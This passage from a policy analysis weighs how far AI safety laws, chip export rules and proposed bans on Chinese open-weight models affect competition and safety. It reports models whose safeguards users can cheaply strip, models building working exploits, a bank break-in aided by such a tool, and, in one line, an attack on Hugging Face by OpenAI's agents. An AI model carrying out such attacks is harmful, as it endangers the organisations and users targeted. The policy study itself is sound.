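The gap between leading developers and followers has changed too little since January 2026 to support either side. It should have narrowed if the new laws had slowed only the leaders, and widened if they had held followers back. The overall gap measured by Epoch AI grew by one month, while the gap in hacking ability measured by UK AISI shrank by two or three. Differences this small could easily come from which models were released and when.

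The followers are also unusual companies. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Z.ai had only $105 million in revenue in 2025, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion. Its progress does not show that entry is easy for an American founder without that kind of backing.

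Critics of safety rules might ask why so few of the successful open-weight followers are American. The committee itself found that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. SB 53 does not forbid open release, and a company that has spent billions on AI has a commercial reason to charge for access. But a developer might also keep its weights private for fear of being blamed for other people's modifications, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish the two motives.

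### Training costs, data and skill

A follower can train a good model for much less than the leader spent. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scores within 2 points of it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the price per FLOP implied by SB 1047's thresholds, Kimi K2.5's training run would have cost about $6 million and GPT-5's about $66 million.

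Leading costs far more than following, because a leader has to pay for the experiments that fail. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 95 times Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025. At that rate, Anthropic spent $2 million, the hypothetical yearly compliance bill used earlier, about every half hour. A safety law adds very little to the billions of dollars a startup already has to raise if it wants to lead.

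Money alone is not enough either. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computing as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but scored slightly lower. Grok 4 was half a year older, so part of the difference reflects progress in methods that Moonshot could learn from. The rest probably depends on data and researchers' skill, which are harder to measure. Z.ai's founders came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, so a strong academic group can become a serious competitor if it finds the money.

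The source of the followers' data is in dispute. The House Homeland Security Committee says much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, and cites federal investigations that found developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers. The committee consulted leading American developers, who would gain from a crackdown. If the finding is right, followers depend partly on access that the leaders are trying to cut off, and the measured gap could widen once they succeed. Anthropic's proposal for sharing reports of such attacks could then affect competition more than its safety reports would.

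Distribution is probably the hardest barrier for a follower to overcome. Google can add a model to products that people already use, while Moonshot has to persuade each customer to try something new. A follower can avoid this problem by publishing its model's weights, because cloud companies will then offer the model to their own customers, but the follower gives up most of the revenue. Some Chinese developers have begun to recover that revenue. The committee says that some big companies must now agree separate terms with the developer before using a new model commercially. It also says that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign use of China's best models. Competition from these models may therefore not last.

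### Chip and procurement rules

American trade policy could affect these competitors much more than any safety law. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

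The rule could limit how large a model DeepSeek or Moonshot can train next. It is a form of pre-approval for chips, with the discretion and delay that critics feared from AI licensing. It also affects competition between cloud companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying customers headquartered in America. An American company building a data centre in Malaysia therefore has an advantage over a Malaysian one.

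The rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December, so nobody can yet measure its effect. Earlier chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from staying within months of the leaders. The new rule may do more because it closes a route that developers had used to get computing power despite those controls. If it keeps their training runs small, those runs will also stay below the compute thresholds in safety laws.

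The House investigation could lead to limits on who may buy Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the investigation's 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than the equipment because companies can modify them, rename them and build them into other products.

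Whatever its security benefits, a ban would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from some of their cheapest competitors, at least for government work. It would also hurt small American companies that build on Chinese weights. A startup that sells software to a federal contractor might have to replace its model, which the committee says can take months, and then pay more for an American one. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 to compete with its own suppliers, but under a ban a new company with government customers could not do the same.

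The recommendations are less one-sided than a ban alone because they include building an American open-weight alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigators considered whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Small companies would lose much less if an American alternative arrived before a ban, because they would not have to buy from the leaders while waiting for it.

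### A safety floor that lasts a few months

Fast following makes entrenchment less of a worry, but it also makes a safety floor that binds only the leaders less effective. If followers reproduce a dangerous ability within four to eight months, the law covers every model with that ability for only those months. A slower pace would make the floor more effective but give the leaders a longer period without competition. Entrenchment and an ineffective floor can also occur together, because danger depends on what a model can do, while entrenchment depends more on who earns the revenue. For example, two companies could keep most of the customers while anyone could download the abilities they sold half a year earlier.

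Hacking shows how quickly this can happen. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of the danger. In July, UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match those jumps. By September, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer had reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The committee adds that users can strip out the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

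Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. The House committee also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. SB 53's release reports and safety frameworks would not have covered that model, because DeepSeek is below the threshold. The White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk also leave out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

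Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. A critic quoted in the article replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities spread without safeguards. A floor that binds only the leaders is most useful when people can use those months to prepare. Such preparation is more realistic for software flaws than for new pathogens, so for biological weapons it matters more that the floor eventually binds the followers too.

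An open-weight model may already have the ability in question by the time a developer does its yearly framework review under SB 53. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal models would arrive in time, but they would help only if the state had someone to read them and could quickly warn the software companies, banks and hospitals most at risk.
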